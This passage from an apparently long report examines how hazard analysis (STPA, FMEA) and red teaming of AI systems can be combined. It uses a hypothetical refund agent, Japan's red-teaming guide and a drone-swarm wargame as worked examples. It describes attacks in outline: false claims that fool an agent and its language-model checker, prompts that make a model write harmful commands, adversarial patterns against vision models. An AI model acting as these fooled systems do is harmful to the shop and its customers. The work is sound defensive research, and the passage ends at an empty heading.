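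In a repeated loop, the analysts propose tests, the testers report what happened, and the analysts revise their work and base the next tests on the revision. This lets the analysts correct their mistakes. After the first round, however, the two groups are no longer independent and may settle into a shared view of where the problems are. A sensible compromise would be to keep the groups apart for the first round and share everything afterwards, while reserving part of each later round for testers who haven't seen the hazard analysis.

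### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

An early attempt to combine testing and hazard analysis for a language model concerned Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) tested what the model could do before they listed its hazards. They acknowledge that this order may seem counterintuitive. Engineers who assess a new pump already know roughly what pumps do and how they break, but nobody knew this about models that write code, so the researchers had to test first.

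The researchers gave Codex programming tasks that became more complex and less precisely specified. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It did badly on programs that run several processes at once, and it couldn't design a large system from a general description.

The researchers then looked for hazards in six areas:

- uses of the model
- its alignment, meaning whether it does what users intend
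- the design of the surrounding system
- law and regulation
- defence and security
- economic and environmental effects

They rated each hazard from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) for severity and from A (frequent) to E (improbable) for probability, and used the test results to inform the probabilities. The combined rating determines who has to act. A hazard rated 2B is unacceptable, and the company should stop and fix it. For one rated 2C, senior managers decide whether to accept the risk. A 1E or 3E is acceptable after a management review. Three of their examples were:

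| Hazard | First rating | Proposed controls | Expected rating | How to check the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex makes it easier to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E | Limits on requests and on some kinds of output | 3E | Repeated capability tests |
| Codex writes code that treats some groups unfairly | 2B | Usage rules, blocked outputs, documentation, better training data | 2C | Red teaming and repeated capability tests |
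| Codex adds more bugs to code that already contains some | 2B | Code-analysis tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C | Red teaming and human evaluation |

Red teaming comes at the end of this process, as a check on the controls. Khlaaf and colleagues call the size of each control's effect an open question, so the move from 2B to 2C was an expectation that still needed testing. This work is useful but narrow, because testers who only check controls will mostly look at hazards that already have them.

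The first row also depends heavily on the capability tests. The weapons hazard got an E because Codex couldn't design large systems. Coding models have since become far more capable, so nobody could reuse that rating today. The researchers anticipated this and recommended continuing the tests throughout the product's life. Microsoft's red team faces the same problem when it uses what it knows about a model's capabilities to save effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues see little point in testing a small model with instructions hidden in a code it can't read, but a team that skips this test needs to reconsider it when a larger model replaces the small one.

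There is little public evidence of what became of OpenAI's method. Pamela Mishkin, one of its two primary authors, was also an author of OpenAI's 2024 account of external red teaming. In a footnote to that account, Ahmad and colleagues write that the risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex "laid the groundwork" for the external red teaming OpenAI has done since DALL-E 2 in 2022. The process they describe still includes working out threats before testing starts, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the ratings and the table of controls, which are the parts that make the Codex work a hazard analysis.

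### One round with the refund agent

The shop could run its own loop on a test copy of its systems. The staff take three rows from their analysis, and also give one tester an hour to try anything without seeing the table. With invented results, the first round might look like this:

| Hazard | Unsafe control action | Test | Result | Change to the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: the shop has paid a refund it doesn't owe | The limit check doesn't hold two $190 refunds for one false $380 claim | Claim to have returned a coffee machine and ask for two payments | Both payments go out in 7 of 20 attempts | Apply the $200 limit to the total for each order |
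| H1 | The agent pays again when the payment system is slow | Delay the payment system's replies by a minute | No double payments in 50 attempts, because the payment system rejects repeats | List this protection as a control and retest after updates |
| H2: a refund that the shop owes is overdue | The limit check holds a valid $90 refund when no approver is at work | Make a valid claim just before a long holiday | The refund waits nine days and nobody gets an alert | Add the missing alert as a cause |
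| None | None | Free testing: report a heater that smells of burning | The agent asks the customer to plug it in and film the fault | Add a loss, a hazard and new unsafe control actions |

The agent didn't pay twice in the second row's test, but the test was still useful because it showed the staff that they rely on a safeguard nobody had listed. If they deleted the row, whoever chose the shop's next payment system wouldn't know that it has to reject repeated requests.

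The heater doesn't fit any of the existing rows. The customer didn't try to trick the agent, and shops often ask for proof of a fault. The analysts had chosen losses that concerned money and private details, so none of their hazards covered a house fire. Their diagram included the command "reply to the customer", but they had only considered how a reply could cost money or reveal somebody's details. Every later step in STPA follows from the losses, so a missing loss leaves a gap in all of them.

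The staff now add a loss and a hazard:

- L4: A customer or somebody else is injured.
- H4: A customer is using a product that the shop has reason to think is dangerous (L4).

They then go through the types of unsafe control action again for "reply to the customer". The agent may give a harmful reply, as it did here. It may fail to give a necessary one, for example by not telling a customer who reports smoke to stop using the product. Or it may give the warning too late, after ten messages about the refund. The tester found only the first. The other two come from the analysis and apply to swollen batteries and broken child seats as well as heaters. If the staff had only told the agent never to ask for films of heaters, they would have fixed just that one example.

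For the loop to work, the shop has to be able to trace each row from the loss to the test and back. Tetteh and colleagues did most of this for their hazard-analysis tool. They derived each of the tool's rules from a chain of loss, hazard, unsafe control action and constraint, and linked the rule to the point in the software that enforces it. The shop could add the test and its latest result to such a chain. Staff could then look up which results no longer apply when the shop changes the limit check. Mylius notes that some modelling software supports this kind of traceability for STPA, and that companies can often reuse parts of a first analysis, which should make later rounds less work.

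The testers' notes matter for the same reason. OpenAI has its testers record their findings in a set format, which commonly includes the exact prompts and replies, the kind of risk, how severe it is and why. The company can then turn findings into automated tests. People write the first examples, and a program produces many variations. The shop could do this with the seven successful claims for the coffee machine and run the whole set after every update. But a growing set of old attacks can become another checklist, so the shop should keep the hour of free testing.

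### Correcting the fault tree

Test results can also change the probabilities in an analysis. The shop's original fault tree gave a probability of about 0.003 that a request would end in a wrong refund. That figure was based on the assumption that the limit check misses a tenth of a fooled agent's refunds, no matter which message fooled the agent.

To check this, the testers collect 50 messages that fool the agent and count how many of the resulting refunds get past the limit check. Thirty do, or 60%. The check uses a language model similar to the agent's and reads the customer's message before deciding whether a payment is suspicious, so a story that fools the agent will often get past the check too.

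The staff put the new figure into the AND gate:

0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012

The order record is still wrong once in 1,000 requests, so the OR gate now gives:

1 − (1 − 0.012) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.013

The shop should expect about 13 wrong refunds in every 1,000 requests, where it had expected three.

The tests showed that the analysis was wrong to treat the two failures as independent. The check may well miss only a tenth of ordinary mistakes, such as a refund for the wrong item. But the AND gate should use the probability that the check fails *given that a message has fooled the agent*, which is much higher.

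The correction also changes which repair is best. Making the agent half as easy to fool would reduce wrong refunds from three to two in every 1,000 requests according to the original tree, and from 13 to seven according to the corrected one. The shop could instead replace the check's language model with a simple rule that compares each refund with the warehouse's records. This rule would fail for different reasons than the agent does. If it really does miss only a tenth of the refunds from a fooled agent, the total falls back to three, so replacing the check helps more than improving the agent.

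These figures are rough. With only 50 messages, the true share that gets past the check could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, or between 10 and 15 wrong refunds per 1,000 requests. The 0.02 is more doubtful, because the tests don't measure how often real customers will send such messages. For this situation, Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian statistics, where analysts start with an expert's estimate and adjust it as evidence arrives. They want developers to keep updating their risk models with red-team results and real incidents.

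### Japan's fifteen steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is an unusually detailed official account of how to get from risks to tests. It covers systems built on language models and has 15 steps:

1. In steps 1 to 5, the organisation forms a red team, finds the money and any outside help, plans the exercise, sets up access and agrees whom to contact if something goes wrong.
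2. In step 6, the team writes risk scenarios, which describe where in the system a threat could arise and what damage would follow.
3. In step 7, it turns these into attack scenarios, which set out where an attacker would get in and which methods the attacker would combine.
4. In step 8, it carries out the attacks.
5. In steps 9 and 10, it keeps records, closes its temporary accounts and restores any defences that it had relaxed.
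6. In steps 11 to 13, it analyses the results and checks the facts with the people who run the system, who then report on what the findings mean for the business.
7. In steps 14 and 15, the system's managers plan and make improvements, then check them, if necessary with another round of red teaming.

One of the institute's examples is a system that runs commands written by a language model. In the risk scenario, the model writes a harmful command and the system runs it, which could shut down the whole service. The attack scenario divides this into three questions: whether a malicious prompt can get past the filters and reach the model, whether it can make the model write a harmful command, and whether the system will run that command despite any checks on the output. The attack succeeds only if all three answers are yes, so the three events go below an AND gate. As with the refund agent,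 the team shouldn't assume they are independent.

Step 8 also has three stages. The team first tries many known attacks on the model, usually with automated tools. It then adapts the promising ones to its attack scenarios, and finally uses them against the whole system. The institute warns that the tools report many successes that aren't real, so experts have to check the results by hand. An attack that works may also need several attempts, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt.

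The Japan AI Safety Institute tried out its method on a company chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal documents, and reported the results in its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025). The team wrote seven risk scenarios. Some involved an attacker, such as one planting false information in the documents. Others could result from ordinary mistakes, such as an administrator uploading a confidential file or a user entering garbled text.

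The team rated each scenario for its impact and for how feasible the attack was, then chose which to test. On the institute's sample scale, eight of the nine combinations are rated medium or high, so the scale excludes very little by itself. The team left out one scenario, in which the chatbot shows employees documents they have no right to read. The damage could be high, but the team considered the attack unlikely because nobody managed access rights in that environment. This seems reasonable, but the reason would no longer apply if the company later introduced access rights. The institute asks teams to write down why they accept or reject a scenario, so a later team could notice the change.

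A more serious weakness is that the specialist who plans and carries out the attacks also leads the work on the risk scenarios. The institute tries to broaden the search by bringing in data scientists, subject experts and managers, and by having the team imagine different kinds of users. It also says teams must cover seven safety topics, including privacy, fairness and harmful output, and rework their scenarios if they have neglected one. But the team itself judges how much each topic matters for the system. For the company chatbot, it gave fairness a low priority. If a manager started using the chatbot to compare candidates for promotion, that judgement would be wrong, and the tests based on it would miss the problem.

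If testers discover a new weakness during step 8, they should change their attack scenarios or add new ones. After the tests, the managers can reassess likelihood and damage on the same scales the team used in step 6. The report still includes high-risk scenarios that the team, for ethical or legal reasons, decided not to test. A team should also ask whether each surprise belongs to an existing risk scenario. The heater would need a new risk scenario, because it involves no attack and a new attack scenario alone wouldn't help.

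The method also needs updating as new kinds of system appear. In July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) revised a companion guide containing the safety topics so that it covers AI agents.

### When a fix needs its own test

Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix cycles", which Microsoft used to make its Phi-3 language models safer. They warn that a repair may create a new risk. For example, the shop's staff might respond to the heater case by instructing the agent to tell customers to get rid of dangerous products at once. If a customer then throws the heater away, the warehouse never receives it, and the limit check holds the refund because there's no record of a return. The repair for H4 has led to H2, so it needs its own row and test.

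The loop has to stop at some point. In computer security, the usual aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker, and Bullwinkel and colleagues apply this to AI. This gives the shop a fairly clear point at which to stop testing for fraud, because few people will spend three days on a trick that earns $190. The same rule doesn't help with the heater, because the customer has nothing to gain from the fire and extra effort wouldn't deter them.

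## Does combining the two find more than either alone?

If the shop adds a red team to its hazard analysis, its list of hazards will almost certainly grow, because a second search can't make the first list shorter. The shop needs to know whether a red team adds more than a second hazard analysis would for the same money, but nobody seems to have tested that on an AI system. The nearest thing is an exercise in which one team used hazard analysis to defend an AI system and another used hazard analysis to plan attacks. Researchers in medicine, engineering and software security have made more careful comparisons, but mostly between different kinds of analysis or between different kinds of testing.

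### Hazard analysis for deliberate attacks

Both teams in the exercise used versions of STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to deliberate attacks. The first three steps are the same as in STPA, but in the last one the analysts ask how an attacker could cause each unsafe control action as well as how it could happen by accident. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) argues that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in whether somebody means harm. Removing a flaw may therefore prevent both.

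The refund agent has a flaw of this kind, because the human approver sees only the agent's summary. A customer can get a wrong refund by confusing two parcels or by lying, and access to the warehouse's records would probably stop both. But a liar can adapt, for example by returning an empty box so that the warehouse logs a return. An honest customer won't do that, so analysts who consider only accidents have less reason to ask how someone might get around a new control.

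Security teams more often start from the attacker. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, contrast the two approaches for an AI data centre that has to withstand a hostile state. They call an approach tactical if it starts from threats, relies on technical controls and assesses design choices. A strategic approach starts from goals and losses, considers people and organisations as well as machines, and uses the results to guide the design. A list of losses also goes out of date more slowly than a list of attack methods. But a team that starts from losses may forget one, as the shop's analysts did, and then overlook every attack that leads to it.

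### A drone swarm guarding a base

In March 2026, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute presented a wargame about an AI-run drone swarm that watches the perimeter of a military base. One human operator supervises the swarm. An AI agent turns the operator's instructions into missions, a computer-vision model picks out people and objects, and flight software steers the drones.

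The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections, and they gave priority to protections that would work in many situations. The attackers had to modify the method because they knew little about the defenders' design. They began by working out what any system with this job would have to do:

- decide on a mission plan
- avoid obstacles and other aircraft
- turn the plan into actions
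- keep each drone stable and on its route
- recognise and remember anything worth reporting

All five tasks had a place in the defenders' system. The attackers then looked for unsafe control actions within these tasks and preferred attacks that would work against many possible designs. They also listed what they would need to find out by reconnaissance.

Both teams named the same four losses: death or injury, lost equipment, failure to defend the base, and leaked information. The defenders listed death or injury first, while the attackers listed leaked information first. If the order reflects their priorities, a red team that took its priorities from the defenders would have examined the wrong loss first.

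The two lists of hazards were also similar. The attackers covered the defenders' seven hazards with five broader ones, such as a drone flying too close to the ground. They also listed a sixth, that a drone becomes uncontrollable. The defenders missed it, although it is obvious in hindsight and they were following a procedure designed to prevent such omissions. Walsh and colleagues had reason to expect agreement at this stage, since hazards don't depend on how a system works inside.

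The teams agreed much less about attacks. The attackers came up with 21:

| Question about each attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Was it relevant to the defenders' system? | 20 were, 1 wasn't |
| Had the defenders anticipated it? | 10 yes, 11 no |
| Did it succeed? | 3 fully, 7 partly, 11 not at all |

The attackers wasted little effort, considering that they had to guess at the design. The defenders' record is harder to judge. They failed to anticipate 11 attacks, but only 10 attacks succeeded even in part, so at least one attack they hadn't foreseen failed anyway. Walsh and colleagues don't report how many of the successful attacks were among the 11. If nearly all of them were, anticipating an attack usually helped the defenders stop it, but if the successes were spread evenly across anticipated and unanticipated attacks, the analysis helped them less.

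Three attacks on the alarm had mixed results. Each aimed to make a drone miss an intruder or see one without raising an alert. The first relied on impersonating friendly forces and failed because the defenders had planned a system of identification tags. Another used a diversion and succeeded because the drones leave their planned route to investigate anything ambiguous, and the defenders had no protection against abuse of this behavior.

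The remaining attack used a visual pattern designed to make the computer-vision model fail. The defenders had considered training the model to resist such patterns and processing its input to weaken their effect. Neither team could work out on paper whether these measures would be enough, and Walsh and colleagues concluded that the case needed practical red teaming.

This is probably the best evidence in the exercise for using both methods. The analysis had narrowed a vague worry about fooling the drones down to one model, one type of attack and two possible protections, which a red team could test quickly. Everybody already agreed that the diversion would work, so it needed a design change more than a test. A shop with a small testing budget could sort its own table the same way and spend the money on the rows its staff can't settle by argument.

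But people can also be wrong about questions they consider settled. The identification tags would stop an impersonator only if the drones could read them reliably in bad weather, and a field test might show that they can't. The teams seem to have decided most results by discussion. They even assigned a result to all 21 attacks, apparently including the one they thought only a practical test could decide. The ten successes are therefore judgements that an attack would work rather than demonstrations.

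There are other reasons for caution. This was a single exercise, and Walsh and colleagues have described it only in slides, which list 20 of the 21 attacks. They don't report how many people took part, how long they worked or who judged the results.

They conclude that STPA-Sec directs red teams towards the whole system. Sinha and colleagues, whose research also came from the institute, had criticised AI red teams for attacking only the model. The attackers in the wargame did think more widely, and their list included interfering with sensors and communications and overloading the human operator with alerts. But a team with no training in STPA might have had the same ideas. Since both sides used related methods, the exercise can't show whether a structured red team finds more than one that is free to try anything.

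It shows that a second team can find a lot that the first missed, even when both use much the same method. This supports having two teams more strongly than it supports giving them different methods.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The attackers found some things the defenders had missed, but nobody knows what both teams overlooked. Capture–recapture, a technique ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many hazards remain undiscovered. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

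Suppose the shop's analysts find 30 hazards in the refund agent. A red team working separately finds 20, and 12 hazards are on both lists. The shop then knows of 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 hazards. The analysts had found 12 of the red team's 20, or 60%. If the red team's findings are a fair sample of all the hazards, then the analysts' 30 are about 60% of the total:

30 × 20 / 12 = 50

By this estimate, both teams missed 12 hazards, and their combined coverage is 38 out of 50, or 76%.

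The calculation depends on the two teams working independently. Suppose the analysts brief the red team, which then spends most of its time confirming hazards on the analysts' list. The red team again finds 20 hazards, but 18 are already on the list. The estimated total falls to 30 × 20 / 18, or about 33. The shop knows of 32, so the staff would conclude that they had only one hazard left to find. But the refund agent is no safer, and the shop knows of six fewer hazards than it would have without the briefing.

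The estimate can be too low even without a briefing, because two teams that never speak to each other may still rely on the same incomplete diagram, or find the same easy hazards and miss the same difficult ones.

The estimate can also be too high, if the teams are good at finding different things. Suppose the refund agent really has 50 hazards. Half of them are visible in the design, and half appear only in the agent's behaviour. The analysts find 80% of the hazards in the design and 20% of those in the behaviour, and the red team does the opposite. Each team finds 25 hazards. If chance decides which ones they find within each half, they'll have about eight in common. The table compares this with a case in which both teams are better at finding hazards in the design:

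| Strengths of the two teams | Found by both | Known to the shop | Estimated total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 8 | 42 | 78 | 50 |
| The same | 17 | 33 | 37 | 50 |

The shop learns much more from the teams with different strengths, but the estimate makes its position look far worse. With those teams, the estimate is that 36 hazards remain to be found, when only eight do. With similar teams, the estimate is four, when 17 remain. This is a problem when using the estimate to judge a combination of hazard analysis and red teaming, because the two are combined precisely because they should have different strengths.

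In practice, both errors may occur at once, and nobody can measure how much they cancel out. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same hazard. If a stricter reader accepted only 10 of the 12 matches in the original example, the estimate would rise from 50 to 60. If a more lenient reader accepted 14, it would fall to 43. The shop could reasonably use the estimate to decide whether to keep looking, but it shouldn't promise that it has found 76% of the hazards.

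### Two workshops on one clinic

Potts and colleagues made such an estimate for a community service in London in which pharmacists look after patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, examined the service on the same day. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, the workshop technique based on "what if?" questions. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of FMEA. Both groups had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the service's tasks.

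The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. Two researchers then compared the lists:

| List | Full match on the other list | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT (61 risks) | 17 | 11 | 33 |
| FMEA (72 risks) | 16 | 14 | 42 |

More than half of the risks on each list had no match at all on the other, and some of these were serious. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to examine further. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk of somebody recording the wrong dose.

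Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that the service had 190 risks in total. The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, so both groups would have missed the remaining 80 or so.

They could also check the lists against earlier work on the same service, which included investigations of incidents, interviews with staff and the minutes of its governance board. Investigators had found serious problems in communication between the service and others, particularly patients' family doctors, which both workshops largely missed. The diagram covered only the tasks that the service controlled, so neither group had much reason to look beyond them. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic took blood samples. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because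 it didn't fit the procedure.

The estimate of 190 can't account for such gaps. Both groups were very unlikely to find a risk outside the diagram, so it's best to read the figure as a rough estimate of the risks inside it. The same would be true if the shop gave two teams of analysts the same diagram of its refund system.

It's also unclear how much of the difference between the lists came from the techniques. The groups had different members, and Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and had few risks in common. A second FMEA might therefore have added as much at the clinic as SWIFT did. Potts and colleagues judged FMEA the more effective technique, partly because that group found more risks and more serious ones, but the FMEA group also had three times as long. The SWIFT group listed more than twice as many risks per hour. The FMEA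 group spent some of its time on scores and causes, which SWIFT doesn't require in the same detail.

Like the refund agent, the clinic has a sequence of steps, a computer record and a person who makes decisions. For red teaming, the comparison with earlier investigations is more relevant than the one between the workshops. The workshop groups reasoned from a description of the service, while the investigators learned from what had happened in it, and their findings overlapped even less than those of the two workshops. This supports the idea that people find different hazards on paper and in practice. But the investigators had waited for things to go wrong in ordinary use, whereas a red team tries to make them go wrong, and the investigations had lasted much longer than a day.

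### FMEA and STPA on one car system

Comparisons like this are uncommon because most teams use only one technique. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies; 49 used a single technique and 12 used two. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out a further problem for STPA, which is that its creators, or people who helped to develop it, carried out many of the published comparisons.

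Sulaman and his colleagues made their own comparison on a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver about an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study. Another, with 20 years of industry experience, then did an FMEA from the same documents without reviewing the STPA results. They estimated that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

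The STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA found 21. Thirteen appeared in both, so there were 30 different hazards. Each analysis alone found about 70% of these, and the other added eight or nine. The overlap gives an estimate of 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards in total, so both analysts might have missed about six.

Matching the hazards took some judgement, even on this small system. In two cases, a single hazard from the STPA covered two from the FMEA. Merging each of those pairs leaves the FMEA with 19 hazards, 11 of them shared, and changes the estimate to 38. That's a small change, but descriptions of what a language model might do are usually much vaguer than descriptions of a brake, so matching them would leave more room for disagreement.

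The two analysts did find some different kinds of problem. Only the STPA included the car braking unnecessarily, while only the FMEA included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors. Sulaman and colleagues had expected STPA to do better on software errors because its supporters claim this, but they saw almost no difference. The STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for messages that arrive late or not at all.

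The FMEA found eight hazards that the STPA missed, which doesn't fit well with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. But each method had only one analyst, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. The analyst who used FMEA had far more experience and might have found those eight hazards with STPA too. Neither analyst found any hazard due to human error, even though the driver can override the brakes. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves too little human input for such hazards to come up.

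An experiment with more people gave a result more favourable to STPA. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students into three groups. The students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA than with the other two, but STPA took them longer. They found all three about equally easy to use and understand. A requirement describes what the software must do to prevent a hazard, so it isn't quite the same as a hazard. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also limit their conclusion about time to analysts with little or no experience.

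These figures, like the techniques themselves, apply better to a narrow deployment such as the refund agent than to a general-purpose AI model. Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to one AI deployment, but the same researchers used all three. None of these engineering studies included a red team.

### Testing with and without a list

A software security study comes closer to comparing targeted and open-ended red teaming. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) looked for security weaknesses in OpenMRS, a medical-records system that clinics use in many countries. For systematic testing, students and researchers wrote 131 step-by-step test cases, based mainly on a published security standard, and two people carried out each one. For exploratory testing, 62 students each spent three hours trying whatever seemed promising.

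| Result | Systematic testing | Exploratory testing |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found | 37 | 185 |
| Weaknesses rated more severe | 32 | 165 |
| Weaknesses that no other technique found | 11 | 157 |
| Categories covered, out of ten on a standard list | 9 | 7 |
| Average found per hour by student teams | 0.69 | 2.22 |

Exploratory testers found five times as many weaknesses as systematic testers, but 119 of their 185 were of one broad type, in which the system treats something a user types as code or a command. Systematic testers covered every category that the study could test, and they found slightly more problems with logins and passwords (13, against ten for exploratory testers). A manager might prefer exploratory testing to find as many serious weaknesses as possible, or systematic testing to learn whether the system has some weakness of each kind.

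The difference in numbers is partly due to the size of the group. Sixty-two people bring more ideas than a small team does, but they often reported the same problem. Together they spent 186 hours on exploratory testing and found 185 different weaknesses, about one an hour, which is less than half the teams' average rate.

Elder and colleagues were repeating an earlier study that had found the opposite in three other medical-records systems. In that study, systematic testing revealed 136 weaknesses and exploratory testing only 13. Six people did the exploratory testing on one system, and one person did it on each of the others. The test cases also differed from those Elder and colleagues used. More than 40% of them concerned the logs that record what users do, and 99 of the 136 weaknesses were in that area. Which approach finds more therefore seems to depend heavily on who explores and what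 the test cases cover, and neither study shows that one approach is better in general.

#### A check on the overlap estimate

Elder and colleagues also used two automated techniques on OpenMRS. One sent altered inputs to the running system and found 23 weaknesses. The other scanned the source code for suspicious patterns and found 823, only one of which was also found by another technique. These results provide a rare check on the overlap estimate because they show some of what the systematic and exploratory testers both missed.

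The totals for all four techniques, and the number of weaknesses unique to each, imply that the two groups of testers had 24 weaknesses in common. Between them they knew of 37 + 185 − 24 = 198. The estimated total is:

37 × 185 / 24 ≈ 285

This suggests that both groups had missed about 87 weaknesses. The automated techniques found 835 that neither group had. Many of these were minor, and some might be hard for an attacker to use, because the researchers counted anything that could lead to a breach. But the code scan alone found at least 141 that they rated more severe, still well above 87.

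The estimate was too low for reasons that also apply to AI. Both groups of testers used the system from the outside, so both had trouble finding flaws that are easier to see in the source code. Similarly, two red teams that can only send prompts to a chatbot might agree closely about its weaknesses and both overlook how it stores customers' data. The two groups of testers were also not independent. The students did their exploratory testing after writing systematic test cases for OpenMRS earlier in the same course, so they had in effect been briefed.

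#### How far this applies to AI

None of the techniques in this study was a hazard analysis. The systematic testers worked from a list, but it came mostly from a general standard rather than an analysis of how OpenMRS could harm a patient. A list of loss scenarios for the refund agent would be more specific, and it's hard to guess whether testers would find more or fewer hazards with it. Feffer and colleagues' simulation of red-team instructions doesn't answer this either, because they didn't count distinct hazards.

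Counting would also be harder. Elder and colleagues treated two findings as separate weaknesses only if a programmer could fix each independently. Using this and similar rules, they reduced 787 correct alerts from the automated tests of the running system to 23 weaknesses. That rule works less well for a language model, because a developer may have no way to fix one bad answer without changing others. If 20 differently worded stories persuade the refund agent to pay for goods that nobody returned, one team might record 20 hazards and another might record one. The shop would have to agree on a counting rule with both teams before they started, because otherwise the same findings could produce a large overlap or a tiny one.

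## What do third-party red teams add?

Two teams are likely to miss the same hazards if they work from the same diagram or the same manager's briefing. The online shop could reduce this problem by hiring testers who have never seen its diagram and whose careers don't depend on its managers. But the shop would still choose, brief and pay these testers and decide which of its systems they can reach, so they could easily still miss the same hazards.

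### Four things an outsider might bring

Outside testers may bring independence, expertise, different methods or knowledge of users whom the developer's staff rarely meet, but few bring all four. For example, a security firm can be independent of the developer without knowing how customers complain in Vietnamese. A toxicologist employed by the developer has expertise but is not independent.

Independence matters most when staff are under pressure to find nothing, as was the tester in China whose boss hinted that the red team should lose. Ahmad and colleagues add that people trust results more when the testers have no real or apparent conflict of interest. Expertise matters when a layperson can't recognise a bad answer. OpenAI had scientists test how well its o1 models could plan biological experiments. The US Defense Department included clinicians among the more than 200 people who tested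 chatbots for military medicine, according to MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, sorts outside assessments by purpose. The examples in the last column apply its scheme to the refund agent:

| Purpose | What the outsiders do | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Check the developer's own assessment | Repeat the coffee machine test and see whether about a third of the false claims still succeed |
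| Robustness | Test the same safety claim by other methods | Try to get false refunds without having seen the shop's tests |
| Supplementation | Provide skills or staff that the developer lacks | Have a product-safety engineer write tests about dangerous goods |

Much of the confirmation work involves no attack. Reviewers may read only the developer's documents, for example to judge whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking ability or just skill at puzzles. They can also look for bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. This may reveal that the developer's tests left out a whole group of users, but it won't uncover behaviour that appears only when the system runs.

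Red teaming belongs mainly under robustness. The Forum's examples of outsiders with their own methods are METR, which tests how well models can do AI research by themselves, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against its developers. The Forum also mentions that outsiders could bring methods from safety engineering. A developer with a good red team and no safety engineers might therefore gain more from an outside hazard analysis than from more red teaming.

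### Attackers, ordinary users and a fixed list

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* covers three public exercises that Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, ran with government partners in late 2024. The paper's assessment of the exercises is favourable, but several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence and so are partly assessing their own work.

The largest of these red teams was part of a pilot for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme of the US standards institute NIST. Any adult living in the United States could join online, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a TV guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions and a travel planner invent facts. These failures stood in for more serious ones, such as revealing private or dangerous information instead of a plot twist. This let the public take part without handling anything harmful, but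 an application that protects plot twists might still reveal someone's address.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report. Besides the red teaming, the pilot included a short list of fixed prompts and a field test in which people used the applications normally. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

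| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each kind of testing gave the worst score for one application. By relying on the red team alone, the meal planner's developer would have missed how badly the application did on eight fixed prompts, which included requests from people with a nut allergy and coeliac disease. Anyone could have written those prompts from a list of the diets that people follow.

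This is some of the most direct evidence that different kinds of testing complement each other, but it is fragile. The scores are examples, and NIST may have picked them to show a contrast. With only three to eight fixed prompts per scenario, one or two bad answers could change a score a lot. The scores for red teaming and ordinary use also average expert annotators' judgements with the testers' own ratings, while the scores for fixed prompts use the annotators' judgements alone. Without the testers' ratings, the TV guide does slightly worse in red teaming (3.75) than in ordinary use (3.58), so ordinary use gave the worst score only because the users were so dissatisfied.

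In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators also couldn't decide in 111. An application could break the rules by withholding permitted information as well as by releasing forbidden information. An STPA team considers the same two possibilities when it examines a command that a controller might withhold or give wrongly.

In a questionnaire, NIST asked red team members whether they had produced harmful results outside the scenario they were testing. Any developer could copy this question, which gives testers on a targeted exercise a place to report unexpected results, such as the refund agent's advice about the smoking heater. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind.

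### Asking testers about the list of risks

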